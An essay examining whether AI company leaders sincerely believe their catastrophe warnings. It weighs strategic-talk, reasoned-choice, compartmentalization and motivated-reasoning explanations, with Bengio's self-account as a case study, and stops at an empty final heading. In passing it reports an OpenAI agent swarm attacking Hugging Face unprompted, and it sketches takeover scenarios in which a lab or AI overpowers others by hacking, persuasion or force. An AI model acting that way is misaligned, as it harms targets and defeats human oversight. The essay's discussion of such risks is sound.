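# Do AI Leaders Believe Their Own Warnings? Compartmentalization and Motivated Reasoning Among Builders of Dangerous Technology

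## What the question is, and the terms it needs

Several leaders of the top artificial intelligence (AI) companies say the technology could end in catastrophe, perhaps in human extinction, and their companies keep building it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said in September 2025 that he saw a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has put the risk as high as 20 percent. Can someone who gives such warnings be sincere while acting as if the risk were low? What evidence would show that what such people say differs from what guides their actions?

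AI researchers have long been familiar with the puzzle, but it reached a mass audience in September 2026, when a resignation at Anthropic set off a public argument about extinction. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* gave the obvious response to the warnings as "Then why are you racing to build it?" and reported that critics see them as either hypocrisy or marketing. In the companies' favor, the column also noted that their staff work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so a warning that sounds like hype to outsiders may be based on something the speaker has seen.

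### What the leaders have said

The exact wording of the figures matters, since a chance that AI "goes bad" and a chance that it kills everyone are different claims.

At a summit held by the news outlet Axios in Washington on 17 September 2025, Axios' chief executive, Jim VandeHei, asked Amodei for his "p(doom)". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) explains the term as shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Amodei said he hated the term, but gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He did not define "badly". Scribner notes that some speakers use "doom" to mean the literal death of everyone, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Scribner also gives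 Amodei's estimate as a range, 10 to 25 percent, for "a catastrophic outcome". We can't tell from these estimates how likely he thinks extinction is.

Musk's 20 percent is the top of a range he gave at an investment summit in Riyadh in October 2024, when he said that AI would most likely be great, with a 10 to 20 percent chance "that it goes bad". He was raising billions of dollars for xAI at the time (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). In July 2025, after xAI released Grok 4, he said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to a bad outcome because he would at least like to be alive to see it. Since then he has become vaguer. In July 2026 Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, pressed him on the 10 to 20 percent in an interview, which is partly transcribed in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He answered once that the risk is "not zero" and once with a remark about the heat death of the universe.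 According to a summary attached to the transcript, he kept the old estimate, but neither answer includes it. On 1 December 2026 he repeated to Tablet magazine that the chance of a superintelligence destroying humanity is not zero, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026).

Asked in September 2026 about a 10 percent chance of extinction, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, declined to give a figure and said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate. He added that "whether it's 10 or eight or six" the companies carry a tremendous responsibility (The News International, *OpenAI's Sam Altman rules out IPO this year*, 2026). He also said that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would defy his investors if he had to pause or stop (Shontell, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, 2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar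 Pichai, has said he is optimistic and has called the underlying risk "actually pretty high". Lila Ibrahim, chief AI readiness officer of Google DeepMind, signed a 2023 statement on reducing the risk of extinction from AI (Fortune, 2026).

The most specific estimate, with both an outcome and a timeframe, comes from someone less senior. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. Some builders do not share the worry at all. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", so his work building AI does not conflict with his beliefs about its risks.

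Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped to found the field, estimates 10 to 20 percent himself, but he told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that inside a lab, a figure of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Reading the figure as shorthand for uncertainty only partly resolves the puzzle, because a passenger who has no idea whether the plane will hold together has about as good a reason to stay on the ground as one who has seen a measured failure rate.

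### Professed and operative belief

A man who smokes twenty cigarettes a day tells his son that smoking kills. That is his professed belief, meaning what he says he believes, whether or not he is sincere. His operative belief is the one that guides his choices, plans and reactions, and it is harder to identify. His smoking alone does not reveal it, because he may sincerely believe the warning but be addicted, or think the pleasure is worth ten years of life. The rest of his conduct is better evidence. He is treating the danger as real if he pays for extra life insurance, keeps smoke away from the baby and dreads his chest X-ray, but probably isn't if he makes detailed plans for his nineties and is unconcerned by a persistent cough.

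Likewise, an AI chief executive's decision to keep building does not by itself show that she thinks the risk is low. Her other choices are also evidence. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), for example, mentions OpenAI's decisions to pause training runs while it strengthened its safeguards. Even a pause is ambiguous, since a company may also stop a training run to protect its reputation.

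Beliefs come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, so Amodei's 25 percent is a professed credence. People can act as if their credence were lower than the one they profess, without ever thinking that there is no danger. For example, someone might say 25 percent and mean it, but arrange her affairs as a person would at 2 percent.

One route to the operative credence is revealed belief, which an observer infers from choices a person makes with their own stakes, apart from the incentives of the job. A possible example is how much someone saves for old age. Minton Beddoes tried a hypothetical version on Musk, asking whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20 percent chance of blowing up and killing him. The transcript gives his reply as "Yes, but you can't do anything about it." That could mean he would board, or that the comparison fails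 because nobody can opt out of the risk from AI. Either way, he was answering a hypothetical question and did not have to make the choice.

### Discomfort, and ways around it

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts or acting against one's beliefs. A woman who thinks air travel is wrecking the climate may feel it after booking a flight to a beach. Psychologists hold that people reduce the discomfort by changing one of the conflicting thoughts or actions. She can cancel the flight or decide that one seat makes no difference.

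Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants, usually without the person noticing. For example, a patient who gets a bad test result might spend the evening reading about the test's error rate, though he would have accepted a good result without checking. Each step of his reasoning may be sound, but he is biased in choosing which results to check.

Self-deception is forming or keeping a false belief, against the evidence one has, because one wants it to be true. The stock example is the husband who has found the hotel receipts and heard the phone calls but remains convinced that his wife is faithful. Motivated reasoning often leads to self-deception, but it can also lead to a true belief. A patient who wants to believe his test was faulty may discover that it really was.

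Compartmentalization is holding a belief that you use in some settings but not in others where it also matters. For example, a statistics teacher explains on Tuesday why lottery tickets lose money on average, then buys one on Friday, hoping to come out ahead, without thinking of the lesson. She would still give the right answer if anyone asked her about the odds, and she has not argued herself out of what she taught.

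Dissonance is a discomfort, motivated reasoning is a way of removing it, and compartmentalization is a way of avoiding it. The last two differ in how a person reacts when someone points out that her act conflicts with her belief. If someone reminds the teacher of Tuesday's class while she is paying, she should feel caught out. The traveler will feel little, because she has already decided that one seat makes no difference. An AI executive who explains fluently why his company must carry on looks more like the traveler than the teacher, though his explanation may be correct.

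Intelligence agencies and weapons programs also use the word "compartmentalization", but for a rule that workers learn only what their task requires. "Need-to-know secrecy" is a clearer name for that rule. An engineer working under it lacks the information, whereas the teacher has it and does not use it.

Saying different things in different settings also doesn't show that someone is compartmentalizing. On 3 September 2026 Altman told Axios that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". Four days later he said that anyone who wanted a company now had "genius-level employees in every area of expertise". The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* contrasts the two statements, but a person can believe both, because a technology could help small firms and still endanger everyone. Stronger evidence of compartmentalization would be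 a leader who believes in the danger but doesn't take it into account when deciding how fast to build.

### Lying, error, weakness of will and an inner split

Four quite different men could tell their sons that smoking kills and then light up.

One father who smokes is lying when he warns his son about it. He thinks the doctors exaggerate, but he gives the warning because fathers are supposed to. Another believes that smoking kills but wrongly thinks his low-tar brand is harmless, so his conduct follows from his beliefs. A weak-willed man believes the warning and thinks, with the cigarette in his hand, that he ought to put it out, but he smokes it anyway. A man with an inner split believes the warning when he talks to his son, but when he smokes on the balcony after dinner he doesn't think of the danger, so he has no judgment to overrule.

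These men can't be told apart just by watching them smoke. To identify the liar, we would want to hear what he says to friends who will keep it private. The man in error should change brands once he reads a good study of low-tar cigarettes. The weak-willed man tends to regret smoking and to take steps to stop himself, such as giving his pack to a colleague. The man with a split needs only a reminder of the danger while he is smoking on the balcony, and his surprise would be evidence that he had kept the two beliefs apart.

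All of this also applies to a chief executive who warns of catastrophe and keeps building, with a few differences. Lies about risk can exaggerate it or hide it. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes him in its headline as saying, in September 2026, that "for too long the industry lied" about AI risks. He presumably meant that companies had hidden a danger, not that they had invented one. An executive may be mistaken about the risk itself or about her own part in it, as when she rightly thinks AI is dangerous but wrongly thinks her company makes it safer. She shows weakness of will only if she approves the next training run while judging that she ought not to. Musk's remarks to The Economist do not fit that description. He said that he could not stop AI if he wanted to, and that perhaps nobody should press a stop button if one existed, because abundance for all is the most likely outcome.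 He was arguing for continuing, whereas a weak-willed person would continue against his own judgment.

### Four views, and where they part

The leaders' conduct has four competing explanations. The strategic-talk view is that they issue warnings for strategic reasons, not to express what they believe. The reasoned-choice view is that they believe the warnings but continue because they think stopping would not lower the risk. The compartment view is that they believe the warnings, but this belief does not affect their decisions about their work. The motivated-estimate view is that their interests distort the judgments they rely on to justify continuing.

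The first of these is common in the press. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) told readers not to buy Amodei's "doomerism" and observed that the regulation he wants is the kind his company can afford. That identifies a purpose but does not show insincerity, since people can profit from saying what they believe. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei complains that everyone assumes exaggeration and no one asks "what if they're right?" That is a fair question about AI, but answering it would not show whether the warnings are sincere, because a warning can be true even if the person who gives it does not believe it.

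On the reasoned-choice view, a leader should be guided by the difference between the chance of catastrophe if her company continues and the chance if it stops, rather than by the 25 percent figure alone. If she puts both at 25 percent, stopping would not reduce the risk, but if she thinks it would lower the chance to 15 percent, stopping would make the world much safer. None of the figures that leaders have given publicly is an estimate of this difference. Amodei comes close to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", which implies that one company's withdrawal would not prevent it. Later in 2026 he called for pacing the frontier, and Altman and Musk said they wanted the same (Ronacher, *P(doom)*, 2026). A leader could consistently believe that a slowdown would help if all the companies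 joined it but would achieve little if only one did. Defenders of the motivated-estimate view would scrutinize this judgment because so much money and standing depends on it.

Which view is right depends partly on what believing requires. The compartment view can survive if sincere assent is enough, but it is hard to defend if a belief must also shape conduct, since an idle belief would then hardly count as a belief. The motivated-estimate view depends on whether a job, a payment or an assigned side in an argument changes what people believe, and by how much, which experiments can test. History provides evidence on all four views, since physicists who built nuclear weapons and managers who launched space shuttles also worked on things they had reason to fear, and some of them left a record of what they thought at the time. AI leaders are also leaving a record, in private messages and in what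 they have or have not been willing to give up, which one can compare with the percentages they quote on stage.

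## Two views that find no inner split

On both the strategic-talk view and the reasoned-choice view, a leader acts on what he believes, so he has no inner conflict to manage.

### The warnings as strategy

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argued that warning about AI's dangers helps sell it. He was writing in October, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar share offerings. He reasoned that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a product that could end the species. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he wrote. AI is also expensive and unpopular, so its makers have to convince people that it is good enough to let into every part of their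 lives.

Richard Seymour made a similar case from the left in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He borrowed the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who coined it for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Seymour argues that when insiders say their product might kill everyone, they are also saying that their work matters more than anyone else's and deserves unprecedented investment.

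Seymour thinks the extinction story also distracts from damage that AI is already doing. Paris Marx (2026) argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that tales of rogue AI win press coverage and impress investors, while the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves. Gary Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of the industry, wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that constant attention to the end of the world has made the situation worse.

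Another charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. Politicians who believe that a product could kill everyone may let only a few large, well-connected firms make it. Charles Wilcox (2026), writing from the political right in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom* a week after Anthropic's record-setting share offering in November, called the offering the culmination of a years-long campaign to amplify fears and rig the industry's rules. In the same week LeCun, who has his own AI company and so a stake in the dispute, wrote on X that Amodei had always been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal". Open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, compete with the models that Anthropic sells. Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, reports that Anthropic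 says it never sought a ban.

Speakers also give up little by issuing warnings. Economists call a statement cheap talk when an honest person and a bluffer would both lose almost nothing by making it. Dave Karpf, a critic who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, observed in September in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was very concerned about AI yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". In a companion piece, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf added that Amodei was winning the race he wanted slowed, and that his company was boasting of a $30 trillion market.

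Several of these critics do not accuse anyone of lying. Serazio says the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". Seymour, in Jacobin, does not doubt that Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon believe what they say. Coxon is the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic started the September argument. Marcus rejects Coxon's forecast but values his account of what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic think. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that in October LeCun called Amodei "deluded", which implies that Amodei believes what he says. That fits badly with LeCun's November charge of a long campaign for control, unless he thinks Amodei exaggerates a danger he also believes in. The critics make a good case that warnings help the companies, but most of them make a much weaker case, or none, that the speakers do not mean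 them.

### What the old record can and cannot show

The usual reply is that the fear is older than the companies. By 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to shape the field of AI safety, was publishing papers arguing that superintelligent AI could destroy all human life. Sean Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, concludes that people who spelled out their fears when the subject was still science fiction have "earned the right to be treated as sincere". According to openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the claim that AI warnings are a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false", since he had worked in the field since before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He granted that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

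Scott Alexander (2026) gives the fullest version of the reply in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He notes that Amodei was debating the risks of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped that they could cooperate. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. If people with no commercial stake hold the belief so widely, a chief executive could plausibly hold it too.

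If talk of extinction were good for business, we would also expect more companies to engage in it. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, written in late 2024, reviewed public statements by the leaders of the largest technology firms and found that only Musk had said outright that AI threatens human existence. Zuckerberg had called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had compared AI to a microwave oven. Altman's public statements also became more reassuring as OpenAI grew. In February 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but in November 2023 he said he did not think we would all go extinct. Obsolete argues that companies offer reassurance because they fear regulation. This explanation is incomplete because Meta and Amazon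 have other sources of income, and a firm whose whole value depends on superintelligence may profit from alarm that would only embarrass a retailer.

Warnings about AI have also done the companies some harm. After Hubinger publicly backed Coxon, the computer scientist Cal Newport told readers in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that they should be angry, endorsed Marcus's call to boycott Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products, and suggested that Congress act next. LeCun, in his interview with Forlini, called the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Kitson (2026) reported in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* that the United States blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models in June 2026. It is unclear how much the company's own warnings contributed to that decision, but a firm that describes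 its product as a danger to the world can hardly expect the state to restrict only its rivals.

All this is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear to sell AI, but it does not show that a leader means what he says today. A leader who was frightened in 2013 may have since lost his fear and kept using the same language because investors and legislators respond to it. The survey measures what researchers think, and a chief executive can cite their figures while privately disagreeing with them. A backlash does not prove that nobody planned a campaign either, since companies sometimes run campaigns that backfire. Altman's record is hard for either side to explain. He sounded frightened before he had a company, reassuring while he was building it up, and grave again in 2026. If he adopted one of those tones strategically, it could as easily have been the reassuring one.

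### Why a believer might build it anyway

Leaders who answer the charge of hypocrisy usually say that the technology will arrive with or without them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states, and that rushing would be reckless. He describes Anthropic's course as a middle way, in which the company builds carefully, succeeds commercially and so makes other companies compete on safety. He calls this a "race to the top".

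The argument depends on four premises: somebody will build very powerful AI whatever this company does; it matters a great deal who builds it; this company is more careful than those that would replace it; and its competing does not speed up the others enough to cancel the benefit of its care. Leaders often defend the first three premises but seldom the fourth.

Goedecke explains why the second premise seems so strong to people in the field, and why it makes them want to work on AI rather than avoid it. Many of them think that an AI powerful enough to end humanity could also save it, if somebody first solves alignment, the problem of giving AI goals that people share. Many also expect a "hard takeoff", in which the first system able to improve itself quickly becomes far more capable than anything else. The laboratory that owned such a system could stop all the others by hacking, persuasion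 or force, so the race would have only one winner. A researcher who thinks she can build a safe system therefore has a reason to work hard, and to fear that a less careful team will get there first. Seymour summarizes this reasoning in Jacobin as "The risk is the justification", though he thinks the whole scenario is a fantasy.

In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) believes the leaders mean what they say. He draws on Kevin Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles*, and takes its major theme to be the rivalry among Amodei, Altman and Musk, each of whom thinks the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI. Cowen says it is too cynical to attribute their conduct to money, since they already have plenty. He thinks each sincerely believes the world would be best served if his own company won, which also suits his selfish interests. This supports the leaders'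 sincerity but weakens their argument. At most one company can be the most careful, so if each of the three leaders continues because he thinks the other two are worse, at least two of them are wrong.

The history of the companies also bears on the fourth premise, because people worried about a race twice responded by founding another competitor. According to Jacobin, fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 to compete with DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Huamani (2026) recounts in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI to start a company that has long presented itself as the more responsible one.

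In his testimony on openparliament.ca, Krueger disputes the first premise. He thinks the leaders are desperate, a few years from building something that scares them, and would like somebody to step in and defuse the race. He thinks they wrongly assume that nobody can. The race depends on enormous stocks of specialized chips, and governments could prevent anyone from getting them. Besides the argument from inevitability, he lists the desire for "tons of money" as a motive and, for some people in the industry, a wish to see AI replace humanity.

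### Twenty percent against twenty-one

A hypothetical case shows how much the reasoned-choice view can explain. Suppose a leader thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if her firm continues and 21 percent if it stops. When she tells an audience that the risk is 20 percent, they ask why she doesn't stop. But by her own estimates, stopping would raise the risk. If catastrophe means extinction, one percentage point equals 80 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people, so she has a strong reason to continue. The same would be true if her estimates were 60 and 61 percent, because only the difference matters.

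Nobody can measure a gap that small. A medical trial would need about 25,000 patients in each group to detect a difference between 20 and 21 percent with the usual reliability. She has only one world and no control group, so she has to estimate the figure from guesses. Suppose she thinks that her firm's safety work lowers the risk by three points and that its presence in the race raises it by two, because it hurries its rivals. Continuing then lowers the risk from 21 percent to 20. If hurrying its rivals adds four points instead, continuing raises the risk to 22 percent and she should stop, but she would have no experience from which to learn which number was right.

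The gap can be knowable even when the overall risk is uncertain. A doctor may be unsure whether a patient's chance of a stroke is 10 or 30 percent and still know that a drug will lower it, because other patients have taken the drug. AI leaders have no such evidence. They rely on arguments about how competitors would behave, and the competitors rely on arguments about them. Because the leaders' judgment is so hard to check, money and status could easily bias it without their noticing. Critics who are sure that one company's withdrawal would make the world safer can't measure the gap either.

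Amodei's essay complicates the calculation by counting benefits as well as dangers. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Someone who gives such benefits enough weight could rationally continue even at 22 percent against 21.

### A known risk and ordinary values

AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, argues that people can keep building AI while believing that their own work makes extinction more likely, without being evil or deceiving themselves. Most of the harm from extinction would fall on others, while much of the gain from a risky project goes to the person who runs it. That person will therefore take more risk than is good for everyone, as a factory owner does when the smoke blows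 over someone else's town.

Grace imagines a person who must decide whether to deploy the largest AI model yet or try to call the project off. He believes that models become a threat to humanity at some scale, but he thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that this model is dangerous. He cares a lot about the future of humanity, though less than ten times as much as he cares about his career. A 1 percent risk to humanity therefore matters less to him than losing a tenth of his career, so if calling off the project would harm his career by more than that, deploying the model serves what he values. In a smaller example, a customer chooses between an AI lawyer for $100 and a human one for $10,000. She believes that relying on such systems is gradually taking power away from humanity, and she minds, but her own purchase makes very little difference, so she hires the AI and saves $9,900.

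Competition further weakens the reason to hold back, because if someone else will deploy the model anyway, declining to deploy it protects the world very little. Here AI Impacts comes close to the argument that leaders give in public, but reaches a different conclusion. Amodei says that careful builders make the world safer, whereas Grace's decision-maker may know that he makes it more dangerous and goes ahead because the danger falls mostly on other people. Leaders have an obvious reason to prefer Amodei's version in public, whichever one motivates them.

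The argument fits some leaders' forecasts better than others. Grace points out that the harm would often take decades to arrive, and people care less about strangers in the future than about themselves now. Hubinger's forecast covers only the next ten years, which would put his own life at stake. A short horizon makes the bargain worse for the person taking it, but the imbalance remains because a chief executive would suffer one of 8 billion deaths and collect a far larger share of the profits.

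### What each view predicts

If the strategic-talk view is right, leaders should sound less alarmed when their audience has nothing to give them. Senior employees should also be less worried than junior ones, because the people who design a campaign know that it is one. Samuel Marks of Anthropic reports the opposite about rank, writing on X, in a post Newport quotes, that "in general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Marks was speaking publicly about his own employer, so his statement is limited evidence. An anonymous employee of one leading company told Obsolete that they had discussed the matter with "basically everyone relevant" in very private settings and found that the concern was usually genuine. This account is secondhand, but it is the right sort of evidence because it concerns what people say in private.

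The reasoned-choice view predicts that a leader will give roughly the same figure in private as in public. It also predicts that she will worry about the gap and ask colleagues whether rivals would slow down if her company did, where her engineers would go if it closed, and how much its latest release has hurried everyone else. A leader who privately puts the risk at 20 percent but never asks such questions would fit neither view.

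Leaders' sacrifices are hard to interpret. A leader who issues warnings strategically will avoid sacrifices, or make only those that the publicity justifies. A leader who believes the warnings and thinks that her company lowers the risk will pay for safety work and accept delays, but she will not shut down, and she may well sell shares to stay in the race. Karpf's criticism of the share offering therefore applies to both kinds of leader. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI postponed its own offering in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts, though a company can have financial reasons to wait. The employees who gave up equity when they left are a clearer case, but they are not the people who stayed to run the companies.

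Leaders' responses to a proposed joint slowdown should be the best way to tell the two views apart. A leader who has made a reasoned choice continues because others would carry on without her. An enforceable agreement that bound everyone would remove that reason, so she should want one even if her company lost its lead. A leader whose warnings are strategic should praise the idea but resist the terms, or favor terms that hurt his rivals more than his own company.

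*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday in September 2026. Amodei had proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like that of employees, that companies in democratic countries then agree on limits, and that governments finally seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic only to the first step, and OpenAI made the same commitment. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, but Zuckerberg and Huang did not. Zuckerberg said each laboratory already had the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, and Huang said market forces were enough, so their opposition at least matched their professed view of the risk (Huamani collected the statements).

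Amodei also explained his change of mind, as someone who had reasoned his way to a choice should be able to. He writes in his September essay that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI development, and because that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, and he thought an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger.

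A skeptic can accept all of that and still object that the proposal asked little of its author. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but a leader who feared for the species might be expected to give up some of that advantage. Amodei compares the embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who Karpf objects have an effect only because a government can punish the bank. Huamani and Chan point out that any of the companies could in theory slow down alone at any time. A leader who believes in the one-point gap can answer that slowing down alone would not help, but that answer would not justify turning down an enforceable limit that also bound her rivals.

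## The view that the belief is kept apart from the work

On the compartment view, a leader believes that AI could kill everyone, and says so when asked, but she doesn't think of it when she sets a launch date, and she doesn't notice the omission. She differs from a leader who continues because she thinks stopping would raise the risk from 20 percent to 21, since that leader has considered the danger in deciding whether to keep working. Whether a belief that doesn't affect her work still counts as a belief is a separate question. Philosophers have explained how a mind could get into this state, mostly with harmless examples.

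### How someone can know a thing for one purpose only

The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Even with the 20-degree margin he allowed each belief, all three could not be true. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), he explained that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, and that he drew on different fragments in different situations. The belief that the street and railroad were parallel belonged to both fragments, but the other two beliefs never came up together, so he didn't notice the contradiction. When he considered them together, he immediately changed his mind and decided that both ran roughly northeast-southwest.

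Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes how Lewis might have behaved. If asked which way was north, he would have pointed across the street when he was on Nassau Street, but along the track when he was on the train. A single set of beliefs that were all "always on" would not lead him to do both. Egan compares belief to an atlas, an image he takes from the philosopher Seth Yalcin. He prefers it to the single map that philosophers often use as a comparison, because people turn to different pages of an atlas for different journeys.

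Lewis's beliefs contradicted each other, but an AI executive's need not, since "AI may kill everyone" and "we launch in March" can both be true. She would be more like a friend of Egan's who was watching a movie at home when a thunderstorm cut the power. The friend went upstairs to check email on the computer and felt foolish on flipping the switch. The friend knew that computers need electricity but didn't use that knowledge when deciding to go upstairs.

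A person can use two sets of beliefs at the same time. Egan describes a shrewd chess player who wins his own game while sincerely giving his classmates terrible advice about theirs. An executive could likewise draw on one set of beliefs to answer a question about extinction and another to approve a product schedule in the same meeting.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, explain the general idea with telephone books. In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized "reverse" phone books, which listed people by number instead of by name. These contained the same information as ordinary ones, but a hacker who had only a number could find the name in seconds. Memory can work the same way. Elga and Rayo imagine a man named Jack who, when asked where Beatrice Ogden lives, can say at once that it is apartment 23-H, but who can't remember his neighbor's name when he is standing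 outside 23-H.

To describe Jack, they write an "access table", which lists the situations in which he has to act or answer and sets beside each the information he can use there. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* they do the same with degrees of belief, so that one person has a family of credences, each tied to a kind of choice. An executive of the kind the compartment view describes might have this table:

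| Situation | Chance of catastrophe she works with |
|---|---|
| A journalist asks about the risk | 20 percent |
| She approves the safety budget | 20 percent |
| She sets a launch date | None comes to mind |

Suppose that three more months of testing would cut the risk by a hundredth, from 20 percent to 19.8. If catastrophe means extinction, the tests would prevent 16 million expected deaths, which is a very good reason to wait. But if she uses only the beliefs in the bottom row, she sees no benefit in the tests to justify the delay, so she launches. Each step of her reasoning is sound, but she has left out the risk of catastrophe, which is the most important thing she knows.

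It is not always a mistake to leave a belief out of a decision. Egan points out that nobody needs to remember the streets of New Brunswick while driving around Baltimore. He also argues that a person with unreliable ways of forming beliefs may do well to quarantine some of the results, so that they don't misdirect everything else she does. An executive who regards her 20 percent estimate of extinction risk as a wild guess might say she is doing this. However, a guess about extinction bears more on the decision to launch a powerful model than on almost anything else. If she uses it in interviews but forgets it at the launch meeting, she is leaving out a belief that is relevant to the decision.

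### Yoshua Bengio's account of himself

Yoshua Bengio, who helped pioneer the methods behind modern AI, has described something like this in his own past. He was a university researcher and did not run a company, but his testimony is valuable because he says he understood the argument that AI was dangerous and kept building it.

Bengio told the story in 2023, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. For most of his career, which began in 1986, he did not think about how people might misuse AI, because the systems were so far from human abilities. Then he read and evaluated a preprint of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned about losing control of superhuman machines. Bengio says he understood Russell's arguments "intellectually" but had not digested what they meant for him and his career.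 He still felt good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" about misuse and catastrophe.

He had started discussions with colleagues in the social sciences and humanities that led to the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI, and he favored rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He thought AI would turn out well with a few adjustments like these.

When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, it had impressed him. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning, and he had spent more than two years working on a method that might close the remaining gap. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, but he now put it at 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He signed an open letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. He also read more about AI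 safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He often thought about his grandchild, who was then 20 months old. He wrote that some days he wished he could brush the whole subject away.

This is only partly a case of compartmentalization. Someone who thinks a danger is a century off can keep working with a clear conscience. Bengio's old forecast gave him a reason not to act, and he changed his conduct when the forecast changed. But the forecast doesn't explain everything he describes. He says it never crossed his mind to ask whether some knowledge could be dangerous, though he had read a book that gave him good reason to ask. The phrase "looking the other way" also suggests that he partly knew there was a danger.

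He wrote this account from memory, after he had changed his mind. Someone who now regards his earlier work as dangerous may remember himself as more evasive than he was, especially when addressing colleagues who have not yet changed their minds. Two years later, in a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he told the story somewhat differently. He said he had known some of the arguments from books and conversations but "didn't take it seriously" until he thought about his children and grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. He credited love with the change, while the 2023 essay gives much more space to chatbots and forecasts.

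The two versions are compatible, since he had no reason to fear for his grandchild until he thought the danger was near. They also agree on the main point, that he knew the arguments for some time before they affected what he did. A letter or diary from 2019 would be better evidence of what he was thinking when he put Russell's book down.

Bengio suggests in the essay that people in his position will brush such thoughts aside, which fits the compartment view, or take comfort in reassuring arguments, which fits the motivated-estimate view.

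### Denying what the danger demands

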